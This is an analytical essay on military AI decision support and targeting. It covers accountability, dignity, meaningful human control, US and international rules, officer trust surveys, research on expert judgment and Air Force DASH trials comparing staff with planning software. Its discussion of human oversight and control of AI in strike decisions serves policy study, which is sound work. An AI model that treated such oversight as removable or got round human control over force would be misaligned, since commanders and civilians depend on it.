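Elish's objection is compatible with the demand for responsibility, but it shows that a signature can meet that demand only if the signer had some control over the result. When the signer had none, blame should move to those who did, such as the commander who set the pace, the officials who accepted the system without adequate tests, or the engineer who chose the cutoff for showing a vehicle on the map. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. This principle prevents anyone from blaming the computer, but it also produces the injustice Elish describes if investigators stop at the operator.

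Human approval also does not guarantee that a court could convict anyone. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so an officer who honestly relied on a wrong label may not have committed one. The ICRC acknowledges that how these systems work and how people interact with them may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce. The state would still be responsible under international law for an unlawful attack, and victims' families might get an admission and compensation from it even if no one went to prison.

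### The choice to kill

Some opponents of machine decisions object even when the target is lawful and the software has made no error. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made an influential version of this argument in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, killing is so grave that whoever does it owes it to the victim to understand that gravity and take personal responsibility for the decision. Software can classify someone as an enemy fighter but cannot grasp what it means for that person to die, so killing on its judgment alone treats a human being as an object to be sorted.

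Much killing in war already fails this test. A gunner who fires at map coordinates may know nothing about the people there, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. People who do think about their victims sometimes kill out of hatred. A villager who could choose in advance would presumably prefer a 2 percent chance of being killed by a machine to a 4 percent chance of being killed by a thoughtful officer.

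A defender can reply that the gunner's commander has at least considered who is likely to be at those coordinates and judged that the attack is worth their deaths. Dignity may also matter for the side doing the killing, because a society whose soldiers never have to make such decisions might go to war more easily. The reply has some force, but it does not answer the villager. Dignity is a reason to prefer a human decision when the expected harm is about the same either way, but a weak reason to accept more deaths.

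The argument also requires the human to make a deliberate choice. An officer who approves 50 targets with one signature has not considered anyone's death, so by Heyns's reasoning the approval adds almost nothing. A force that keeps human approval only as a formality cannot use this argument to defend it.

### Could sparing civilians require following the software?

The most serious objection to all four arguments comes from the law of armed conflict itself. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods so as to minimize incidental harm to civilians. Suppose that over 1,000 strikes the software would wrongly choose 20 civilian targets, and that officers free to overrule it would end up with 35. A commander who lets the officers overrule it appears to have chosen the more harmful method. The human final say would lead to 15 more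 attacks on civilians, and the victims' families would take little comfort in knowing that an identifiable person had authorized each one.

A common, milder form of this argument, reported by the ICRC, is that decision support helps forces comply with the law because it can analyze more information more quickly. The ICRC agrees that such systems may offer benefits if forces design and use them properly, but urges caution about tools that predict events or recommend actions.

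Anyone who argues against a human final say on the grounds that software is more accurate has to show that it is more accurate at the whole decision. A labeling test measures how often the software recognizes a launcher, but not how well it would weigh two deaths in the house next door or whether it would detect that the crew was surrendering.

The number of attacks matters too. If officers choose 100 targets and 10 percent are wrong, they make 10 mistaken strikes. A system that is wrong half as often but produces 300 targets leads to 15. The extra strikes might end the war sooner, so a fair comparison would count the civilians harmed in achieving the same military result. A paper from the Australian Army Research Centre gives a reason to think that greater precision may come with much more force. It examines the "optimistic story" about military AI and discusses a passage by the strategist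 David Kilcullen, who expects the technology to make small teams of regular soldiers more precise and more lethal, and to give armed groups lethality that only large organizations used to have.

An error rate can also go out of date. The ICRC warns that enemies will behave deceptively, which can quickly make training data obsolete, and that machine learning systems can fail in ways testers did not anticipate. For example, a 2 percent error rate from last month's trials is weak evidence of how a system will perform if the enemy has since learned to disguise its launchers as fuel trucks.

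These replies show only that the software's superiority is hard to establish. If careful trials established it for a particular task, such as identifying launchers in open desert, the duty of precaution would give commanders a strong reason to follow the software on that question. They could do so and keep the final say, because a person can have the authority to overrule advice and still have a duty not to do so without a good reason. A commander, for example, may lawfully disregard a legal adviser but would be reckless to do so on a hunch. The people in the chain would still judge proportionality and decide whether to use the system at all.

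### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British organization that works on weapons regulation, introduced the term "meaningful human control" to the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. The term does not specify how much understanding, time and power people need, which helps governments that disagree about particular weapons use the same phrase.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact definition in 2018, with two conditions they call tracking and tracing. Under the tracking condition, the whole system, including its users, must respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts. For example, if the arrival of a school bus is a reason to call off a strike, the system must call off the strike when a bus arrives. Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace the outcome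 to at least one person who understood what the system could do and knew that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve the strike at the last moment. A thoroughly tested weapon that reliably stops when civilians appear might meet both, if its commander understands its limits. An officer who approves a strike request from a line of text might not meet either condition, because nothing on the screen would show the bus and the officer may not know how the software arrives at its labels.

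The ICRC turns the idea into practical requirements for decision support. Users need to be able to understand and challenge the output, check it against another source, and disregard it when appropriate, and they need enough time to deliberate. The ICRC is especially concerned about software that combines several steps. One person may once have identified the vehicle, another estimated the civilian harm and a third chosen the weapon. If a single system does all of this, the officer at the end can decide only whether to trust it. That decision becomes harder as the system takes over more tasks, because a mistake in any of them could have affected the result.

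### What the rules require

No major international or American rule gives a person the final say over every recommendation from military software. The rules that mention human judgment most directly usually apply only to weapons.

| Text | Legal force | What it asks of people | Does it cover advisory software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | Binds the states that have ratified it | Verify targets, weigh civilian harm, cancel unlawful attacks | Yes, when forces use the software for an attack |
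| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Binds the Pentagon | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | No, unless the software is part of a weapon system |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Voluntary | Use AI within a responsible human chain of command; train users to resist automation bias | Yes |
| Drafts of the UN expert group (2025) | None unless states adopt them | Keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | No, because they concern autonomous weapons |
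| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 (2026) | Binds US agencies | Keep AI controllable and commanders accountable | Yes |

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that the directive's phrase about human judgment calls for broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It does not require manual control of the weapon. According to a 2018 US government paper, the appropriate level of human judgment can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

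Its more concrete requirements might do more to protect human judgment than that phrase. A weapon's controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. None of these requirements apply to a program that only recommends targets, even if a strike follows within a minute.

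CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close that gap by treating the whole software-run sequence, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This definition would fit Maven, which connects detection, weapon selection and firing orders. Officials would also have to decide which parts of a large data platform belong to the weapon, since a map that shows targets may also show fuel deliveries.

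In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on June 5, 2026. The Pentagon had 90 days, until September 3, to update it and must now review it every year. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and the 2023 version appears to be the latest published. A law cited by the Congressional Research Service requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change and explain its reasons.

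The order does not require a human in the loop. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them as needed, which a supervisor on the loop could do. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable, but the sentence establishing this refers to obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not to decisions to strike. The order also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance. The guidance had forbidden agencies to take the human out of the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In a defense law passed in December 2024, Congress had separately endorsed human action in carrying out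 such decisions.

The order uses the chain of command to limit companies as well as machines, directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which US forces depend. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that early in 2026 the Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. Both sides could appeal to human control. The Pentagon wanted officials and officers to have the final say, while Anthropic wanted to rule out certain uses whatever those officials decided. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous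 Killing* (2026) presents the dispute as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards.

Observers disagree about the direction of American policy. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the June order and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a turn toward caution. In a letter to the defense secretary a week after the June order, Senator Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. He also asked about systems that recommend targets. The June order supports both readings because it requires rigorous testing and the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The wording of the new directive will affect the human final say more than the order will.

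The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers more software but requires less of states. The United States launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November, and more than 50 states have endorsed the revised version. Those states agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and make judgments that fit the context. The February version called for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the revised version omits this.

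Diplomats have tried to agree on stronger language at the UN in Geneva, where a group of governmental experts meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group works by consensus, so any member of the convention can block an agreement. It met in March 2026, with a report due at the convention's review conference that November. The group's 2025 drafts concern only autonomous weapons. Even if states adopted their wording as a treaty, the treaty would probably not cover an officer who approved Maven's recommendations without reading them, because a person would have intervened.

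### What officers want

Few researchers have asked officers what role they want for themselves in decisions supported by AI. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed students there and at the Naval War College. The students are mid-career and senior officers, many of whom will go on to command large units or advise the generals who do. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports on their trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as those in a crisis that might escalate.

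The study was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random. A researcher can estimate the effect of human oversight, for example, by comparing average trust in systems with and without it, because the other features should balance out. Lushenko found that the officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

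Lushenko also asked how willing officers would be to work alongside AI on the battlefield. In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, he explains that to find out, he varied nine attributes covering how forces use the technology, what results it produces and who oversees it. He notes that earlier studies of Australian and Korean soldiers were mostly descriptive, so they could not show which features of a system cause soldiers to trust it.

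Neither experiment gives the share of officers who want a veto over every recommendation. An officer may trust a system more because a human supervises it but not want to be that human, or may want a veto even over a trustworthy system. The students at two American war colleges also do not represent sergeants in a targeting cell or officers in other countries' forces, who may have different experience with the software and different legal duties.

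Younger personnel might see the matter differently. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) examined the common assumption that cadets will readily trust AI in future wars. The host of Conversations on Strategy, an Army War College podcast, introduced the paper's survey as an extension of Sparrow and Henschke's work on minotaurs, or teams that AI directs. The cadets' views matter because they may one day serve in such teams. But most of them have never had to approve a strike or explain one that went wrong, so their answers are better evidence of what they expect from the technology than of how much authority a commander should keep.

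## Whether experienced officers judge better than the software

Many soldiers and scholars also give a practical reason for leaving the final decision to humans. They argue that experienced people decide better than software because war differs from the settings in which software does well. A new war brings weapons and tactics that are missing from a model's training data. Enemies hide, bluff and change their habits once they learn how the other side finds targets. Reliable information is scarce, and much of what a commander needs to know never reaches a database.

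Suppose software flags forty trucks leaving a town at dusk because the movement resembles a supply unit pulling back. An officer who has spent a year in the district knows that a religious festival starts the next day and that families travel the evening before. The pattern fit the data the software learned from, but it gives the wrong answer here. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, quoted in Just Security, warns that simplified models can draw attention to signs that make sense within a dataset but mislead outside it. Lindsay (2023) notes that critics have recognized since the Cold War that complexity and uncertainty tend to frustrate ambitious military automation.

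The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) concluded that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendations. The competence argument therefore depends on two claims, that software misses context and that experienced people notice what it missed reliably enough to improve the decision. The trucks example supports the second claim only because the officer happens to be right. Another officer might be just as sure that the trucks were for a festival, even though it had ended the week before.

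### How experts recognize a situation

The psychologist Gary Klein showed how experience can produce good decisions quickly. In the 1980s, he and two colleagues studied commanders of firefighting companies, who have to act before they can compare options systematically. Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the commanders usually came up with only one option, though the researchers had expected them to weigh two.

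Klein calls this process recognition-primed decision-making. When a fire resembles earlier ones, a plausible action comes to the commander's mind, and the commander imagines carrying it out. If it seems to work, the crew does it. If it has a flaw, the commander changes it, or turns to the next most plausible action if no easy change fixes the flaw. Commanders learn the patterns they recognize from more than a decade of real and imagined fires. Researchers have since found the same process in other fields, including military command and control.

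The Army's formal planning procedure instead has the staff develop several courses of action and compare them. If Klein is right, an experienced commander under time pressure may have little use for ten machine-made plans, and might gain more from software that looks for flaws in the one plan that came to mind.

Experts often can't explain what they noticed. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not describe how. Researchers took them through particular cases and found a range of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. An officer who rejects a target because of a similar cue may be right but unable to give a reason in the log.

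Researchers in Klein's tradition also study how experts fail. Their field took shape after 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew was trained, and the ship had some of the Navy's most advanced technology, including the Aegis defense system. The Navy responded to the shootdown by starting a research program on decisions under stress.

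### Prediction and judgment

Klein's work concerns how people read a situation. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, defend the human role on different grounds, by distinguishing prediction from judgment. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from the available data, such as whether the shape under a camouflage net is a rocket launcher, and "judgment" to mean deciding how good or bad each possible result would be.

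Suppose the software gives an 85 percent chance that a vehicle is a launcher. Let B be the benefit of destroying a launcher and C the harm of striking anything else. Leaving the law aside, a strike does more good than harm on average if 0.85 × B is greater than 0.15 × C, so C must be less than about 5.7 times B. A commander who thinks a mistaken strike does ten times as much harm as a successful one does good should wait until the probability exceeds about 91 percent. Better image recognition can improve the probability estimate, but it can't settle how much harm a mistaken strike does relative to the benefit of a successful one.

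Goldfarb and Lindsay then apply the economic idea of complements. When bread becomes cheaper, people buy more butter, because they use the two together. Likewise, when predictions become easier to produce, armed forces make more of them, and someone has to decide what matters in each case. They conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war. The software's usefulness depends on the task. The table follows the scheme in Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020).

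| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals easy to define** | Software has the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon fires on the wrong target |
| **Goals hard to define** | People work with software, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

This scheme supports human control over goals better than it supports a human veto over every recommendation. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge that people can sometimes specify their judgment in advance, so that one decision covers many cases. In their medical example, some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, whereas the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient. A commander could likewise set the factor of ten in the morning and let the software apply it all day. Someone would have to judge again only if circumstances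 changed, for instance if ceasefire talks began at noon.

Strategy could be people's comparative advantage, and so the best use of their time, even if they are bad at it. In the same way, a country can have a comparative advantage in wheat even if its neighbor grows wheat more efficiently, as long as the neighbor's lead in other goods is larger. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that judgment is hard, especially with lives at stake, and they expect enemies to attack it with disinformation and moral controversy. They don't claim that people judge well. They show that people have to supply the goals, but not that an experienced officer will choose good ones or predict better than the software.

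### From separate strengths to a better team

Armed forces often combine the case for experience and the case for software into a single argument for using both. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, break it into four steps in their article "Lucy in the Chocolate Factory":

1. People have valuable abilities in decision-making that machines will never match.
2. Machines have valuable abilities that people will never match.
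3. Together, people and machines have more abilities than either has alone.
4. Therefore, they will perform better together than either would alone.

The fourth step follows from the other three only if the person can tell whether they or the software is more likely to be right in a given case. Suppose an analyst is good at spotting inflatable decoys and the software is good at finding vehicles under trees. They do better together than the software alone only if the analyst overrules it about decoys and defers to it about vehicles under trees. An analyst who overrules it equally often in both cases may make the results worse.

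Hill and Gerras reject the fourth step mainly because of speed. They expect fast, complex operations to push people into shortcuts, such as approving recommendations in bundles, which would make human control an illusion. They support this with accounts from Israeli officers and an analogy to a television comedy in which two workers can't keep up with a conveyor belt of chocolates. They don't provide a measured comparison of teams and machines. They also doubt that people are better decision-makers.

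In one experiment, Shane Schweitzer and colleagues found that decision-makers saw job applicants as less human, and less capable of complex thoughts and emotions, when they heard that an algorithm had selected the applicants. If officers react to targets in the same way, software might reduce the compassion that a human final say is supposed to protect. But hiring is very different from choosing bombing targets, so the experiment would need to be run with officers to learn whether they react this way.

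### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors in human judgment, spent several years working with Klein to find out where they disagreed, and they found that they mostly agreed. In their joint article, they conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them, which takes practice and good feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a wider consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under conditions that can be specified.

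A regular environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, a skilled player learns to recognize good bets even though some of them lose. A burning building probably shows signs before it collapses, so a fire commander can learn to recognize them. Long-term politics has far fewer regular patterns to learn. Philip Tetlock studied political forecasts and found that highly educated experts were no better at long-term predictions than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, arguing that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast.

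In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself by examining their tongues with unwashed hands, but each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training through field tests and interviews, and felt strongly that he knew how each would perform in training and in combat. Reports from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate. An officer's conviction that the software is wrong may be equally poor evidence that it is.

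These conditions are a problem for the competence argument, which holds that war is too novel and deceptive for software that learns from past examples. A commander's recognition also depends on past examples, so if the enemy fights in a way that nobody has seen before, the commander's stored patterns may be as misleading as the model's. Klein replies that experts can at least tell when a situation is abnormal, which he considers a mark of expertise. A captain who thinks "this is too quiet" can stop and investigate, whereas a model may label the scene with high confidence. This ability is a good reason to let the captain pause an attack, but it gives less support for trusting the captain's next plan.

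### Which military tasks meet the conditions

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on many professions, and Kahneman and Klein draw on his lists. Test pilots and photo interpreters were among those with real expertise, while intelligence analysts and people who select personnel did poorly despite their experience. The difference between photo interpreters and intelligence analysts matters for decision support because both work on targets. A photo interpreter studies a fixed image, and the object in it is either a tank or not. An analyst who estimates what an enemy headquarters will do next week works from changing evidence and may never learn whether the estimate was sound.

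Most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and unskilled at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. "Experienced officer" is therefore too broad a category, and the table applies Kahneman and Klein's conditions to particular tasks instead.

| Task | Are there regular cues? | Is there prompt feedback? | Weight to give experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying vehicles in clear images | Yes, until the enemy changes its camouflage | Only if someone checks the result | High if analysts learn their results |
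| Directing aircraft on a familiar kind of mission | Mostly | Yes, within minutes or hours | High |
| Estimating who is inside a building | Some, from local habits | Rarely | Moderate, and higher for people who know the area |
| Predicting an enemy commander's next move | Few, because the enemy tries to surprise | Sometimes, within days | Low to moderate; a hunch justifies another look |
| Forecasting whether a strike will widen a war | Very few | Perhaps years later | Low |
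| Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage | The task is not a prediction | No result reveals the right weight | Experience informs the facts but cannot settle the values |

Targeting provides poor feedback because a strike can destroy the evidence that would have shown whether the target was real. If a unit counts every burned-out vehicle as a launcher, its analysts will appear to have an excellent record and will learn nothing from their mistakes. Software trained on those records would repeat the errors.

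Officers get most of their practice in peacetime exercises, which give prompt feedback and let a commander repeat a river crossing until it goes well. But exercise designers decide how the enemy behaves, so officers may partly learn the designers' habits. A year of combat gives officers better knowledge of a real opponent, though that knowledge may apply poorly to the next one.

### Formulas compared with experts

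Kahneman traced some of his doubts about experts to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. It reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasters were mostly clinical psychologists and predicted outcomes such as violence, success at school or relapse into crime. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case.

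Meehl partly blamed a tendency to neglect base rates, which are how often different outcomes occur overall. An analyst who sees a vehicle that looks just like a launcher might forget that fuel trucks outnumber launchers fifty to one on that road. People may also reach different conclusions about the same case on different days, whereas a fixed formula always produces the same result from the same inputs.

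In 1970, Lewis Goldberg showed that inconsistency makes clinicians' judgments less accurate. He had 29 clinicians use scores on the 11 scales of a personality test to judge whether patients in a set of 861 were psychotic or neurotic. He knew the patients' diagnoses from other sources. For each clinician, he calculated the weights that best reproduced that person's judgments, then used them to judge new patients. The model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, although it only applied the clinician's own policy the same way each time. A similar model of a good targeting officer might outperform the officer at the end of a sixteen-hour shift.

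Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a cast. The formula does not account for broken legs because they are too rare, but anyone can see that the professor will stay at home.

An officer is right to override the software when a new fact is clear, missing from the formula and almost decisive. For example, an officer might hear over the radio that friendly troops captured an enemy launcher this morning and are driving it back along the main road. The software correctly identifies a launcher, and the officer correctly refuses to strike it. By contrast, an officer who rejects the label because the vehicle "moves like a truck" is using a cue that the software may already have taken into account,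 perhaps more accurately. Psychologists who favor formulas worry that people see such exceptions too often, so a right to overrule the software for good reasons also permits many overrides for bad ones.

Meehl's results don't transfer directly to war. Researchers could build the formulas because they had records of what happened to similar people, and the patients weren't trying to defeat them. The findings apply best to repeated military tasks with recorded outcomes, such as predicting which engines will fail or which recruits will complete a course. They might apply to labeling vehicles if someone verifies a sample of the labels. They are weak evidence about a surprise landing on a new coast, where there is no record to build a formula from or to inform a general's judgment.

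### The Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has run unusually direct comparisons of military staff and planning software in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). During each two-week event, companies and a team of military coders build tools for part of the work of battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Battle managers then use the tools or compete against them in simulated combat at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. A related event in 2026, MASH, combined several tools.

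| Trial | Task | People alone | Software | People using the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Suggest what to do about a unit or other entity | Baseline only | Error rate on par with people's | Average decision time fell seven-fold; no public accuracy score |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 courses of action in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds; accuracy on par with people's | No public accuracy score |
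| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | 48% viable; about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable; plans in under a minute | No public accuracy score |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes, by one captain's account | No public score | Five or six taskings in that time, by the same account |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and draft courses of action | No public score | No public score | No public score |

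The only measured result the Air Force appears to have released for people using the tools comes from DASH-1. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reports that the teams' average decision time fell seven-fold. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the staff first worked through a scenario without AI, then through a similar one with it. Practice in the first run could account for some of the seven-fold improvement, but probably not all of it. The error-rate comparison covered the machines' answers, and no figure shows how often staff using the tools made the wrong final choice.

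### DASH-2: fast plans with subtle errors

In DASH-2, the software had to choose the best available weapon system for each target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff using traditional methods took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was about 400 times as fast per plan. Air Force Colonel John Ohlund, who was in charge, put the speedup at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), so officials evidently measured speed differently.

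Claude said that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when the sensor may be unable to detect a target through the cloud. Such a plan doesn't look absurd, so a person has to know both the weapon and the forecast to catch the mistake.

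The official account is more favorable. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) calls the software's accuracy "on par with human performance" after only two weeks of development. It adds that changing one algorithm would have raised the validity of the software's recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The two accounts are compatible, because human staff make mistakes too. But two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. If 30 percent of 6,000 solutions were invalid, a staff would have 1,800 invalid ones. This would matter little if the software ranked the valid solutions first, so the accuracy of the top few recommendations would be a more useful figure than the overall rate.

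Like Meehl's broken leg, the cloudy weather was a clear fact that the software left out and that spoiled the plan. But this kind of human advantage can shrink, because weather is much more common than a broken leg and a programmer can add it. Claude expects developers to do so and attributes the gaps to the two-week schedule. People will keep an advantage only on facts that developers haven't anticipated or that never reach the system.

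The trial also exposed gaps in the staff's knowledge. Several Air Force battle managers found it hard to use the Army missile defenses, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities included in the scenarios. One sergeant said he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft when a space sensor might have done the job without putting a crew in danger. Experience had given him a quick answer but narrowed the options he considered. The software ranked its recommendations by the commander's stated intent, so it could also apply goals that a person had put into words. This is close to the division of labor Goldfarb and Lindsay describe, although officers further down the chain have less to decide once the software can apply the intent.

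The trial's final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools. The Department of War reports that evaluators measured speed, quantity and quality, but it gives no separate quality score for people using the tools. That score would be the best available test of whether giving humans the final say improves plans.

### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48

Software did much better in the third trial, held in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British personnel. The participants had to draft fuller courses of action, such as a long-range strike with the aircraft, refueling and electronic support it would need. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans made by people without the tools.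 Those people typically took around 19 minutes.

The result has several limits, and Ohlund described most of them in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The best of several tools scored 97 percent, and the Air Force has not released the others' scores. Picking the best performer after the test exaggerates its quality. If seven tools each had a true rate of 85 percent and each produced 30 plans, the highest score would probably be above 90 percent. Luck could hardly explain a gap as wide as 97 to 48, but a headquarters that bought one of the other tools might get much worse results.

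The winning company also had people put every spreadsheet into a common format and translate the written guidance so that its algorithm could use it. The score therefore reflects careful human preparation as well as the algorithm. During a real campaign, reports arrive late and in conflicting formats, and nobody may have time to tidy them. Henley adds that the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The trial was therefore a limited test of whether the tools had overcome the weakness that Claude saw in DASH-2.

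The organizers gave the human planners an hour to work on a complex scenario outside their normal training and deliberately put them under stress. Most of the planners knew air operations best, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Secrecy rules kept the planners from using their normal networks and real performance data. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and Ohlund said that people often forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, the planners had little chance to develop expertise in this task, so the 48 percent figure does not measure how well experienced planners work on familiar problems.

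That excuse is a problem for the competence argument, because its defenders say that people are most valuable in new situations, and DASH-3 was new to the participants. The best explanation is that there are two kinds of novelty. Although the scenario was new, the briefing contained the facts the participants needed, including the odds that a given missile or jammer would defeat a given target. Software has a clear advantage when the task is to remember and combine many documented facts. In war, the important fact is sometimes missing or false, and this trial did not show whether people or software cope better with that. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme, DASH-3 resembled a task with plentiful data and fairly clear goals, where they would expect software to do well.

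"Viable" is also a modest standard. A viable plan could work, for example because the aircraft have enough fuel and the weapon suits the target, but it may still be a poor choice against an enemy who expects it. Drafting such plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and in AFCEA's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* he called generating courses of action "one small portion of the larger apparatus."

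Even with these limits, the result counts against a general belief that officers plan better than software. It also raises doubt about how well they can check the software's work, since staff who produce a sound plan less than half the time might not recognize a faulty one from a machine. Recognizing a good answer can be much easier than finding it, though. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a puzzle in which people look for a word that links "dive," "light" and "rocket." Few people find the answer, but everyone accepts "sky" once they hear it. A planner might likewise see at once that a proposed route is clever. A subtle error, such as relying on a sensor that can't see through cloud, is harder to spot because the plan looks right until someone checks the detail.

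For this reason, Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's battle network programs, recommends starting with narrow uses in which operators still have a good sense of what the results should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. This would keep human checking meaningful, but the software would not be used on the complex problems where DASH-3 suggests it could help most.

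Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was skeptical at first, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Her account is plausible, but without a score for the finished plans, nobody outside the program can tell whether the staff improved on the AI's outputs. With the best tool, they would have had to repair three bad plans in every hundred without damaging the other 97.

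### The 2026 trials

MASH, in May 2026, was the first event to link the tasks from the three earlier trials. The software suggested options for dealing with a target, ranked the weapons for it and added the supporting forces. Tools from different companies exchanged data through software that the Air Force Research Laboratory had built. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports an Air Force captain's statement that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. This is one user's estimate of speed, and the team had also gained a week of practice.

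Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's trial lead, said that the quality of the plans rose remarkably in the second week, but the official account gives no figures for this. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Accuracy matters more when tools form a chain. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 percent of the time. People who check the output between steps could stop an early mistake from spreading, but they would slow the process somewhat.

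Another DASH followed in July. A photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* says the tools recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during the fight. Such changes test whether people and software notice that a previously correct action is now forbidden. The laboratory's software assessed runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, so the Air Force has data for the comparison, but the official account includes no speed or accuracy results.

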